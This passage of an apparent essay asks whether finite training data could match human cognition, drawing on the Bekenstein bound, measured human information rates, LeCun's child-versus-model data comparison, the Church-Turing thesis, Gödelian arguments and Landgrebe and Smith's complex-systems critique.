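He reached it by thinking about black holes. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never decreases. (Entropy in this sense is closely related to Shannon's, and counts the information needed to specify an object's exact microscopic state.) Suppose somebody drops a box into a black hole. The outside world loses the box's entropy, while the black hole's own entropy rises by an amount that depends on the box's energy and the size of the hole. The hole can't be much smaller than the box, or the box wouldn't fit. If the box contained more entropy than the smallest suitable hole would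 gain, dropping it in would break the second law. So the size and energy of the box must limit its entropy. In bits, the limit is

$$I\le\frac{2\pi RE}{\hbar c\ln 2},$$

where $R$ is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object, $E$ is its total energy, including the energy $mc^2$ of its mass, and $c$ is the speed of light.

A human brain has a mass of about 1.4 kg and fits inside a sphere with a radius of 10 cm. Its mass-energy is about $1.26\times10^{17}$ joules, so the Bekenstein bound on the information it can hold is about $3.6\times10^{42}$ bits. If the mind involves the whole body, a mass of 70 kg and a radius of 1 m give a bound of about $1.8\times10^{45}$ bits. Both bounds are finite. If two different pasts leave a person and their surroundings in the same physical state, the difference between those pasts can't affect anything the person goes on to think. A finite number of states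 therefore limits how much information about the past a person can retain, however detailed that past was.

The bound is also far larger than any training dataset. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training a language model on 15.5 trillion tokens, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion for a more recent model. At a generous 20 bits per token, enough to pick out one of a million possible tokens, 15.5 trillion tokens come to about $3\times10^{14}$ bits. The bound for a brain is about $10^{28}$ times as large. The argument that experience is finite, and that a large enough dataset could therefore hold it, may be right in principle, but it doesn't show that any existing dataset is large enough.

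Critics also cannot use $3.6\times10^{42}$ bits as an estimate of how much information a brain contains. Nearly all the energy in the formula comes from the mass of atoms and stores no memories. Bekenstein and Schiffer calculate that the bound for a typical atom or molecule is about a million bits, but that its electronic states could hold a few tens of bits at most. Treating the brain as 1.4 kg of warm water, whose entropy chemists have measured, gives roughly $6\times10^{26}$ bits, almost all of which describe molecular motion. Turing mentioned estimates of the brain's storage capacity between $10^{10}$ and $10^{15}$ bits, and favoured the lower ones. A computer with the same size and mass as a brain would have the same Bekenstein bound, so the bound gives neither side an advantage.

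Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call the interpretation of the bound as a general limit on information "folklore rather than established fact". Bekenstein left the terms in his formula ambiguous, and physicists argued about them until Horacio Casini found a precise version. *Introduction to Black Hole Thermodynamics* (2024) explains that Casini replaced the product of size and energy with a single well-defined quantity. His proof rests on *relative entropy*. As *Bekenstein Bound for Approximately Local Charged States* (2025) points out, this measures how well someone could distinguish two states and is not the entropy itself. Longo (2024), in *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT*, proved a related limit from first principles but wrote that the original still lacked a complete and general derivation. These proofs concern idealised quantum fields, which are very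 different from brains.

Hayden and Wang also found an exception to the bound when the sender can use all of space and an accelerating receiver can observe only part of it. The bound held for ordinary bits but failed for "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource that is useful for tasks such as checking whether two states match. It held for zero-bits too once the sender also had limited space and energy. The exception probably does little to support the claim that experience is infinite, because the senses deliver ordinary information. For ordinary information, Hayden and Wang review a result by Raphael Bousso that limits the mutual information between a message and any measurement made within a region, however the sender encoded the message. The exact figure for a brain is therefore open to doubt, but there is little reason to think a brain could distinguish infinitely many states. An idealised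 neural network with exact real numbers as its weights is exempt from such limits only because its definition leaves out noise.

### Unbounded but finite at every moment

An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so a finite rate of input gives a finite total. This also counts against a critic who makes only the weaker claim that experience is unbounded in time, not actually infinite.

A dataset that keeps growing is unbounded in the same sense. The data for Motif 3 run through March 2026, and developers can add April's data to the next collection. Every version is finite, but nobody has set a final one. Contrasting an unbounded stream of experience with a finite dataset therefore compares a person's open-ended future with a single version of the dataset.

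The difference in continued learning remains, but developers can reduce it by building systems that gather new data. This difference would exist even if the amount of human experience were quite small.

An unbounded stream of experience also doesn't produce unbounded knowledge, because a brain with finitely many states can't keep a complete record of an endless past. It would eventually have to lose some old distinctions to make room for new ones. Notebooks and libraries delay this loss, for machines as well as for people. The information a person can think with at any age therefore depends on how much of the stream they have taken in and kept. Measured rates of sensory input imply that this amount is far below the physical limit.

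## How much of the stream the mind takes in and keeps

According to Premise 2, human cognition depends on the stream of experience. The amount of information depends on where we measure it between sensory input and physical action. The senses receive far more than people notice, and people notice far more than they remember.

### From the eye to the hand

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the senses gather about a billion bits per second and that human behaviour expresses about ten bits per second.

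The larger figure comes from the cones, the cells in the eye that respond to colour and bright light. Researchers typically measure how much information a nerve cell conveys by presenting the same stimulus many times and treating any variation between the cell's responses as noise. By this method, one cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The eye rarely reaches this capacity because neighbouring cones usually receive nearly the same light and repeat much of each other's signal.

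The retina removes a lot of this repetition before the signal leaves the eye. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Zheng and Meister assume that each fibre fires 50 impulses a second under strong stimulation and that each impulse carries two bits, so the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report a lower estimate of about 10 million, scaled up to a human eye from recordings of guinea-pig cells. According to *The restless brain*, a million bits per second leave the retina, 10,000 reach the input layer of the primary visual cortex, and conscious sight amounts to 100 or fewer. Published figures for the optic nerve therefore differ by a factor of 100. Figures for the other senses are no more certain. A table from the 1980s gives touch a million bits per second, hearing and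 smell 100,000, and taste 1,000, and Xie and Alanwar know of no modern replacement for the touch figure.

Psychologists began to measure behaviour in bits soon after Shannon published his theory. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how Hick, in 1952, timed people choosing among different numbers of options. Each doubling of the number of options added the same delay. Since a doubling adds one bit, people seemed to process information at a constant rate in bits per second.

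Zheng and Meister extend this approach to everyday skills and competitions. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, whereas a keystroke would carry five or six if all of a keyboard's dozens of keys were equally likely. The typist therefore works at about ten bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability, and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

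The result also holds when only the time spent taking in information is counted, so slow fingers do not explain it. A Rubik's cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, and one champion inspected a cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A pack of cards has about $2^{226}$ possible orders, and a memory champion learned one in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits over five minutes is equivalent to 4.9 bits per second.

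"About ten" describes these results loosely, since Zheng and Meister's list includes 39 bits per second for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. But a factor of five hardly matters when the gap to be explained is a factor of 100 million.

### Objections to the ten-bit figure

The measure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains what this leaves out. Hitting a key slightly harder produces the same letter, so it adds no bits. Someone turning one face of a Rubik's cube must position their fingers, steady their grip and correct the movement by touch, yet only the choice of turn counts. A short remark can also convey a lot to a listener who shares the speaker's language and history, because the words only have to refer to things the listener already knows.

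Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. The objection therefore helps a critic who doubts that a dataset could teach a robot to walk over rubble more than one who doubts that a model could plan or hold a conversation.

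People may also learn from things they never consciously notice. Zheng and Meister respond with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, they saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Even if their brains adapted completely, the kittens learned only $\log_2(180/40)\approx 2$ bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other statistics of natural scenes also take few bits to learn, because these statistics are much the same in every part of the visual field, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each part.

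The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the simplest kind of visual learning. No single range of angles describes how faces differ or how cloth folds. Neural networks that recognise images keep improving over millions of photographs, which they could not do if natural images contained only a few bits of learnable structure. Zheng and Meister accept that unnoticed input could in principle shape the brain at more than ten bits per second, but say that nobody has convincingly explained how. So ten bits per second is a good estimate of what people can deliberately take in and use, but it is doubtful as an upper limit on everything they learn.

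### What people remember

Someone who lives for 80 years and is awake for 16 hours a day has about 1.7 billion waking seconds. Over that time, the behavioural rate gives about 17 billion bits, or two gigabytes. The sensory rate gives about $1.7\times10^{18}$ bits, 100 million times as much.

Memory seems to hold less than either. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated what he called the functional information content of memory, meaning the information people can show they have retained. He used measured rates at which people store information in very long-term memory and lose it, and he also calculated how much information they would need for things they do from memory. His estimates were around a billion bits, which is a little more than half a bit per waking second over a life of 80 years.

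| Where the information is counted | Bits per second | Bits over 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cones in the eye | about $10^9$ | $1.7\times10^{18}$ |
| Optic nerve, highest estimate | $10^8$ | $1.7\times10^{17}$ |
| Optic nerve, lowest estimate | $10^6$ | $1.7\times10^{15}$ |
| Conscious sight, upper estimate | 100 | $1.7\times10^{11}$ |
| Deliberate behaviour | about 10 | $1.7\times10^{10}$ |
| Long-term memory (Landauer) | about 0.6 | about $10^9$ |

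Later experiments suggest that memories are more detailed than psychologists used to think. In *Visual Long-Term Memory Has a Massive Storage Capacity for Object Details*, Timothy Brady and colleagues (2008) showed people 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each. Participants could later pick out the object they had seen nearly nine times out of ten, even when the alternative was the same object in a different state. This is impressive, but it doesn't require an enormous number of bits. If participants stored 20 bits per picture, which is a generous estimate, they stored about seven bits per second, well above Landauer's lifetime average but below Zheng and Meister's ten.

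A different challenge concerns the brain's storage capacity. Most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories in the strengths of its synapses, the connections between neurons. Zheng and Meister multiply $10^{14}$ synapses by about five bits each and get $5\times10^{14}$ bits, or roughly 50 terabytes. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) assumes more synapses and gets $2.8\times10^{15}$ bits. It argues that experience requires $9.46\times10^{15}$ bits, 3.4 times what the synapses could hold, so the brain can't be storing it digitally.

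That conclusion follows only if people keep what they experience, and Landauer's results suggest that they lose nearly all of it. (The paper also misstates Landauer's estimate as $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ bits, at least 10,000 times his actual figure.) Digital storage can also hold $9.46\times10^{15}$ bits, which would fit on about 1,200 one-terabyte disks.

Synapses may even be the wrong thing to count. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, lists evidence against them as the long-term store of memories. Every two weeks, the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, replaces most of the tiny spines that carry its synapses. Fruit-fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook suggests that the machinery cells use to read their genes stores memories instead, and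 labels part of this proposal as speculation. Landauer's estimate doesn't depend on where memories are stored, because he based it on what people could remember.

The estimate of a billion bits of memory is far below the hundreds of trillions of bits that the brain's hardware could hold. Landauer speculated that this spare capacity lets people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively. Zheng and Meister similarly point out that it leaves room for inefficient or redundant storage. However, a functional estimate can miss skills that its tests don't measure, such as the way a carpenter's hand adjusts to the grain of the wood, so a billion bits is probably too low for everything a person has learned. But premise 2 in its infinite form requires the missing part to be infinite, and nothing in this evidence suggests that it is.

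### Whether people experience more than they can report

All the behavioural figures measure what people can say or do. A critic may answer that experience is much richer, and that most of it never shows up in what people type or recall in a memory test. When you look up from a page, you seem to see the whole room at once, sharp and in colour.

George Sperling tested an impression like this in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* (1960). He showed people a grid of letters, for example three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. They could name only four or five of the letters, though many insisted that they had seen more. Sperling then played a high, middle or low tone just after the letters disappeared, to tell people which row to report. They named about three of the four letters in that row. Since they did not know beforehand which row he would ask for, about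 nine of the twelve letters must have been available when the tone sounded. If the tone came a second after the letters disappeared, the advantage was gone.

The philosopher Fred Dretske used this kind of result in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) to separate perceiving from thinking. In his example, the statement that a cup has coffee in it conveys that fact and nothing more specific about the cup. Dretske calls this coding the fact in *digital* form. A photograph conveys the same fact along with the shape of the cup, the darkness of the coffee and how full the cup is, which he calls *analog* form. (An image file on a computer is still analog in this sense, because what matters is whether the fact comes with further detail.) In Dretske's account, the senses deliver information in analog form, and cognition begins when somebody extracts one fact and drops the rest. A creature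 that kept every detail and extracted nothing would perceive the cup but believe nothing about it.

The philosopher Ned Block draws a stronger conclusion from Sperling's experiment. In *Perceptual Consciousness Overflows Cognitive Access* (2011), he argues that people consciously experience all or nearly all of the letters, but that the system that keeps them available for speech and reasoning can hold only about four. This explains why Sperling's participants insisted they had seen more than they could name, and why they could do well on any row they were asked to report.

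Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher replied in *What Is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?* (2016) that people see a few items in detail and the rest as a summary, such as the average size and colour of a group of objects, the texture of a surface, or the general character of a scene. The summary covers the whole visual field, so the scene seems full, but recording the summary takes very little information. On this view, people in Sperling's experiment would be aware of letters throughout the grid, but not of which letters they were until the tone directed their attention to a row. Zheng and Meister take a similar view and use the term *subjective inflation*. Sharpness and colour vision fall off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, but people don't notice because they find detail wherever they look.

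Experiments may never settle this dispute, since any evidence about what someone experienced has to come from what the person says or does. But premise 2 doesn't depend much on the outcome. A letter carries at most 4.7 bits, so nine letters carry about 42 bits and four and a half carry about 21. If Block is right, experience in this experiment was about twice as rich as the report, but far from infinitely rich. The extra letters also vanished within a second unless the person attended to them, and after that they could hardly have influenced the person's thinking.

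Sperling's experiment does support premise 3, however. People could name letters from whichever row the tone indicated only because their visual system briefly held most of the grid. A written record of the four letters someone named would be useless to a reader who needed a different row. A person may use only ten bits in a given second, but selects them from a scene containing many others, while a reader of a description has only what its writer selected.

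### A child's eyes and a model's library

Yann LeCun's comparison of a child with a language model starts from the raw visual signal. He gives a four-year-old 16,000 waking hours, two million optic-nerve fibres for the two eyes together, and ten bytes per second for each fibre. A byte is eight bits. The total is

$$16{,}000\times3{,}600\times2{,}000{,}000\times10\approx1.2\times10^{15}\text{ bytes}.$$

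LeCun assumes that a large language model is trained on $10^{13}$ tokens at two bytes each, or $2\times10^{13}$ bytes, so the child has received more than 50 times as much data. He concludes that text alone will not be enough for human-level intelligence.

The result depends heavily on the figure of ten bytes per second for each fibre. That is 80 bits per second, close to the 100 that Zheng and Meister allow for fibres under strong stimulation. The estimate from guinea-pig cells, about ten bits per second per fibre, cuts the child's total to $1.4\times10^{14}$ bytes, seven times the text. The figure in *The restless brain* reduces it to $1.4\times10^{13}$ bytes, less than the text, even if each eye sends a million bits per second. But text can also be compressed. At one bit per character and about four characters per token, LeCun's corpus holds only $5\times10^{12}$ bytes of information,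 so even the child's lowest total is about three times as large.

Much of the visual signal is also redundant. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives more than a billion bytes on LeCun's assumptions and learns almost nothing new about the wall. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) counts images instead of bytes. By the age of five, a child has been awake for about 99 million seconds and has shifted its gaze about 254 million times. Because many of these glances take in nearly the same view, the paper estimates that the child has seen between 10.6 million and 84.8 million images. At 300,000 bytes each, typical for a photograph, the higher estimate comes to $2.5\times10^{13}$ bytes, which is a small fraction of LeCun's total and about the size of his text corpus.

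LeCun has replied that a learner needs redundancy because it can then predict one part of the input from another. He is right, since a stream without redundancy would teach no more than a record of coin tosses, and this means that a count of bytes doesn't measure how much a stream can teach. Repeated views of one thing can teach a lot. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) compared newborn chicks with vision transformers, a type of neural network for images, and found that the networks learned to represent an object's features even from the visual stream of an environment that contained only a single object. It also suggests that animal brains may update themselves about every tenth of a second. At that rate a five-year-old has had about a billion chances to learn from what it sees, so a learner that seems to need few examples may have had a great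 many.

The comparison reverses when the unit is words, because large language models train on far more text than people take in. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that human reasoning is more than processing data. They estimate that a child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million by the age of five, and compare this with 13 trillion training tokens for a large language model, about 350,000 times as many. Other estimates for people are similar. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) gives an upper limit of about ten million words a year for children, and Xie and Alanwar report between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20.

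Newer models have not closed this gap, since Kimi K2 and Motif 3 learned from similar amounts of data. Someone reading 16 hours a day at 238 words a minute, a normal speed for non-fiction, would need about 139,000 years to read Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens, assuming a token averages three quarters of a word. Researchers have trained models on amounts of text closer to what a child takes in, but these are exceptions.

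LeCun and Felin and Holweg do not contradict each other, because they measure human input at different points. At four bits per token, Kimi K2's training data hold about $6\times10^{13}$ bits. This is more than 3,000 times what a person deliberately takes in over 80 years at ten bits per second, but less than a 25,000th of what reaches the senses in that time. To argue that human cognition is richer because the sensory stream is larger, a critic has to show that people use the part of the stream that the behavioural figure of ten bits per second leaves out. People probably use some of it for balance, movement and perhaps visual learning. For facts learned from books and conversation, the model has had far more input than any person.

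The child hears few words, but some of what it lacks in words may come through sight and touch, and some of it came before birth. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the units of DNA. Each base is one of four kinds and can carry two bits, so the whole genome carries at most about 6 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister consider even this a vast overestimate of what the genome contributes to the brain, because many bases have no effect there and many combinations would not produce a working brain.

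The genome is therefore finite, and it is far too small to specify the brain's synapses one by one. That would take $5\times10^{14}$ bits, more than 80,000 times the information the genome contains. The genome can therefore only supply general rules, which the developing brain applies repeatedly. The retina, for instance, has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and cells of the same type connect in the same way wherever they are.

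A few billion bits of inheritance can still greatly reduce how much data a learner needs. Natural selection shaped bodies and brains over hundreds of millions of years, and the genome keeps some of the results, such as a readiness to attend to faces and voices. A language model starts with a network design and a training procedure, which take far fewer bits to write down, and its parameters are usually random at first. So a finite inheritance, rather than the richness of the stream, may partly explain how a child learns to speak from a few tens of millions of words.

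## Whether human thought is computable

Even if people take in only a finite amount of information, they may do something with it that no program can. If so, no model would match human cognition, whatever its dataset contained, and critics wouldn't need to show that experience is unbounded. The usual reply cites the Church-Turing thesis, but people use that name for two very different claims.

### Two theses with one name

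Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed the original thesis in 1936, when a "computer" was a person who did calculations by rote. In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) state it as the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function an idealised human computer can.

Turing supported this by describing how such a clerk works. The clerk's next step depends only on the symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind. The clerk sees a limited number of symbols at once, looks only a limited distance away for the next ones, changes one symbol at a time, and has finitely many states of mind. A Turing machine can copy every step such a clerk takes. Further evidence comes from the four groups of definitions of "computable" that Turing, Church, Stephen Kleene and Emil Post had produced by 1936, which turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Copeland and Shagrir consider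 the thesis well supported, though they agree with Turing that nobody can strictly prove it, because the assumptions about the clerk are not mathematical.

However, the original thesis covers only rote calculation. Someone who recognises a friend in a crowd or thinks of a joke may or may not be following anything like written rules. The original thesis implies that the mind is computable only if all thinking is rote calculation, which is the point in dispute.

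The physical thesis is much broader. Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch independently proposed versions of it in 1985. As Copeland and Shagrir formulate it, a universal Turing machine (one that can run any other Turing machine's program) can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. If that is true, and the brain is a finite physical system, then some program can simulate a brain to any specified accuracy. Given the right starting state and inputs, the program would produce the same words and movements, or at least the same probabilities of them.

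The phrase "to any accuracy" matters because, as Deutsch pointed out, no Turing machine can perfectly simulate a system with continuously varying quantities. Accuracy finer than the brain's own noise would be enough to simulate a brain.

Jaeger and colleagues reject the physical thesis as an unproven conjecture, and they are right that it is unproven. In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir conclude that every version of the thesis remains an open empirical hypothesis. They know of no evidence that any version is false in the actual universe, but they think it premature to assert that any version is true.

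A thesis being unproven gives little reason to expect the brain to be an exception to it. Most of the exceptions that people have proposed involve the *halting problem*, which is to tell, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. No program can do this in every case. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. If it does, D loops forever, and if it doesn't, D stops. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it didn't halt, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

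A machine that solved the halting problem would be a *hypercomputer*, a machine that computes something no Turing machine can. In one design, an ordinary computer stays on Earth and runs a program forever, while an observer flies into a huge, slowly rotating black hole. Time on Earth speeds up without limit relative to the observer, so the computer's endless future fits into a finite stretch of the observer's life. The computer sends a signal if the program halts. If no signal has arrived by the end of that stretch, the observer knows that the program never halts. Copeland and Shagrir say that nobody has shown any hypercomputer to be physically realistic, although this one comes close. If someone built it, the physical thesis would be false, but for reasons that have nothing to do with brains.

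Randomness is a more relevant exception. Church proved that no Turing machine can generate an infinite random sequence, so a brain with an endless source of true randomness would not be strictly computable. But an engineer can attach a random source to a computer. Turing's reply about the differential analyser then applies, because the computer can imitate the brain by matching its probabilities without reproducing the same random outcomes.

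Copeland and Shagrir also separate simulating a system from answering every question about it. A program might predict the position of every planet at any given moment, although no program can work out in general whether such systems stay stable forever. Similarly, a program might simulate everything a person says in the next hour, even if no program could determine whether, given unlimited time, that person would ever change their mind.

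### The argument from Gödel

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can do a specific thing that machines can't. His argument uses Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which is about formal systems. A *formal system* is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, and it is *consistent* if nobody can derive a contradiction in it.

For any consistent system that contains enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system could prove the sentence, it would have proved a falsehood about its own proofs, which leads to a contradiction. So a consistent system can't prove the sentence, and since that is what the sentence asserts, the sentence is true.

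Lucas next argues, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, that a machine producing truths of arithmetic corresponds to some formal system, because it has a fixed set of starting assumptions and operations. The machine therefore can't produce that system's Gödel sentence. A person can see that the sentence is true, so Lucas concludes that the person isn't that machine. Engineers could add the sentence as a new axiom, but the result would be a different machine with a new Gödel sentence, and Lucas could repeat the argument.

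The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. He concluded that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics. If he is right that some mathematical insight is uncomputable, and if brains produce that insight, the physical thesis is false.

The standard reply goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960. Gödel's theorem shows only that if a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove this conditional as well as a person can. To assert the Gödel sentence itself, the person must also know that the system is consistent, so Lucas's argument requires people to be able to tell this for any system that might describe a human mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* calls this highly implausible and reports a wide consensus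 that such arguments fail. To show how hard it can be to judge consistency, it gives the example of Church, who suggested to Gödel in 1932 that the theorem might not apply to a logical system he had devised, which later turned out to be inconsistent.

Lucas replied that people's inconsistencies are mistakes rather than policies, because people usually withdraw one of two contradictory beliefs once they notice the conflict. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could prove any sentence, whereas people with contradictory beliefs don't believe everything. He also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But an inconsistency in someone's beliefs might never be noticed, and having to assume that we are consistent doesn't make it true. A program could also withdraw a belief when it detects a conflict, so this habit doesn't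 distinguish people from machines.

Another objection, from the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, is that constructing a Gödel sentence requires a full specification of the system, and the system that describes a human mind could be too complex for any person to grasp. Each of us might be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one. Lucas replied that computers and other mathematicians could help construct the sentence. Their help might produce it, but it wouldn't show anyone that such a complex system is consistent.

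Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. The philosopher Peter Koellner stresses that Gödel did not claim that his theorems rule out mechanising the mind. In 1951 Gödel concluded from them that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no person could ever solve. He believed the first, because he thought reason would be irrational if it posed questions it couldn't answer, but he knew that this was a philosophical conviction and that his theorems were compatible with either possibility.

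Consistency may also be less of a problem for machines than Lucas assumed. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) distinguishes the formula that logicians usually take to express a system's consistency, which the system can't prove, from a weaker property. Roughly, a system has this property if it has a method that produces, for any given derivation, a proof that the derivation doesn't end in contradiction. Ordinary arithmetic can verify that it has this property, and the paper concludes that machines face no logical barrier to checking their own reasoning. Lucas could still point to the unprovable formula, but he could no longer suggest that a machine must be unable to check its own reliability.

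*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists the Gödelian argument among objections to the idea that computable input-output behaviour could be enough for consciousness. If the argument worked, it would also show that some human behaviour is not computable, because it concerns which sentences a person can correctly assert. Jaeger and colleagues use Gödel only as an analogy. They ask why anyone should expect to formalise the large world that organisms live in if no one can completely formalise arithmetic. But the limit on formal systems counts against computable minds only if minds escape it, and the analogy gives no evidence that they do.

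### Neural networks with infinitely precise weights

The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann looked for computing power beyond a Turing machine's in continuous quantities instead of logic. In *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit* (1995), she described recurrent neural networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs, and let each connection weight be any real number. Such networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can if all the weights are fractions, and more if the weights can be any real numbers.

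The reason is that a single exact number can store infinitely many answers. If all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, there is a weight between 0 and 1 whose $n$th binary digit is 1 if program $n$ halts and 0 if it doesn't. In a simplified version of the method, the network doubles this number, records whether the result is at least 1, subtracts 1 if it is, and repeats. Each round gives one digit, so after $n$ rounds the network has determined whether program $n$ halts. No Turing machine can do this for every $n$.

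This method is like storing every recording ever made in one exact brightness, and noise makes it fail in the same way. Each doubling also doubles any error. If the weight is off by one part in a million, or about $2^{-20}$, the error reaches one half after 19 doublings, and the later digits are meaningless. The network can then decide about 20 cases, which an ordinary computer could do with a list of 20 stored answers.

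Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved a much more general result in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1998). Under broad assumptions about the noise, a network of this kind that has to be reliable can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape, which can do less than a Turing machine. Maass and Eduardo Sontag (1999) then found that if the noise follows a bell curve, such a network can't even reliably retain whether a long input began with a 0 or a 1.

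These theorems apply to fixed networks with no outside memory. People can write things down, so the theorems don't imply that people are limited to what finite automata can do. They do remove the reason for thinking that a brain gains computational power from being continuous. Even without noise, evolution and learning would have had to set the weight correctly to infinitely many digits, and no finite amount of experience could determine which digits were right.

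### Complex systems and missing models

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most developed recent case that AI cannot equal human intelligence. The second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the argument of the first. They argue that such AI is impossible for mathematical reasons, because intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the human body and brain, and nobody can model such systems in a way that lets them run on a computer.

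A *complex system*, as Landgrebe and Smith use the term, is more than a complicated one. *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) counts seven features of such systems. For example, the system's elements and their functions change over time, outside energy keeps it from settling down, its boundary with its surroundings shifts, and small differences in its starting state can grow into large ones. The weather and the stock market are typical cases.

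In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions needed to compute a complex system's dynamics. In reply to the physical thesis, they say they don't consider those dynamics "uncomputable once known", so their argument isn't quite a claim that thought is uncomputable. For a brain, they say, obtaining this information would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. They make a similar point about the theorems that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. These theorems prove that a network with suitable weights exists, but not that training will find it.

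Both points are correct, but they concern whether anyone can find the right program rather than whether thought is computable. They also rest on the assumption that one would find the program by measuring a brain, but developers don't build language models that way.

#### Ergodicity and the "evasive distribution"

The formal core of the argument is about *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if one long run of it gives the same averages as many separate runs. For example, rolling one die a thousand times gives about the same average as rolling a thousand dice once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is $\tfrac12(1.5+0.6)=1.05$, so average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins as often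 as they lose has their wealth multiplied by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$ every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the typical player has about half a percent of the starting stake left, but the expected wealth is about 130 times the stake because a few players win enormous sums.

Someone who knew only the average over all players would badly mispredict what happens to one of them. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning has the same weakness. Developers measure a model's average error on sample data and use it to estimate the error on new cases. That estimate is reliable only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. In their view, human behaviour keeps changing, so new cases never come from the same distribution and no one can sample the behaviour adequately.

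The gamble doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It is non-ergodic, but a program of a few lines can simulate it exactly, and anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can work out the rule. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is simple, but say that it doesn't generalise to real complex systems because these lack recurrent patterns. Their argument then depends on human behaviour having no recurrent patterns, which the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't establish.

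Landgrebe and Smith are right that a changing distribution removes the usual statistical guarantee that a model will succeed. But a model may still succeed without that guarantee, and people don't have one either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. If a brain can do this after only finite experience, then the fact that the world changes doesn't make it impossible.

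#### Conversation

They apply the argument to conversation, which they consider necessary for any general intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes the first edition of the book as saying that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

An earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019), gives the reasons at greater length. It argues that what someone says depends on the context, the conversation so far, and the biographies and intentions of both speakers, so possible conversations are as varied as human culture and no dataset could cover them. It adds that conversations lack the *Markov property*, because what comes next depends on how a conversation reached its present state as well as on the state itself. What comes next also depends on how the listener interprets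 a remark, which no recording contains. A pause, for example, can be an invitation to speak, a sign that the conversation is over, or a battle of wills.

Some of this applied better to the technology of the time. The lack of the Markov property is a problem for a model that uses only the last remark, but a modern language model computes each word from thousands of earlier ones. Recordings also contain indirect evidence about interpretation. If one person says "It's cold in here" and the other answers "I'll shut the window", the reply shows that the listener took the remark as a request. A learner can use this evidence, although it is incomplete and a transcript may contain none about how a silence was interpreted.

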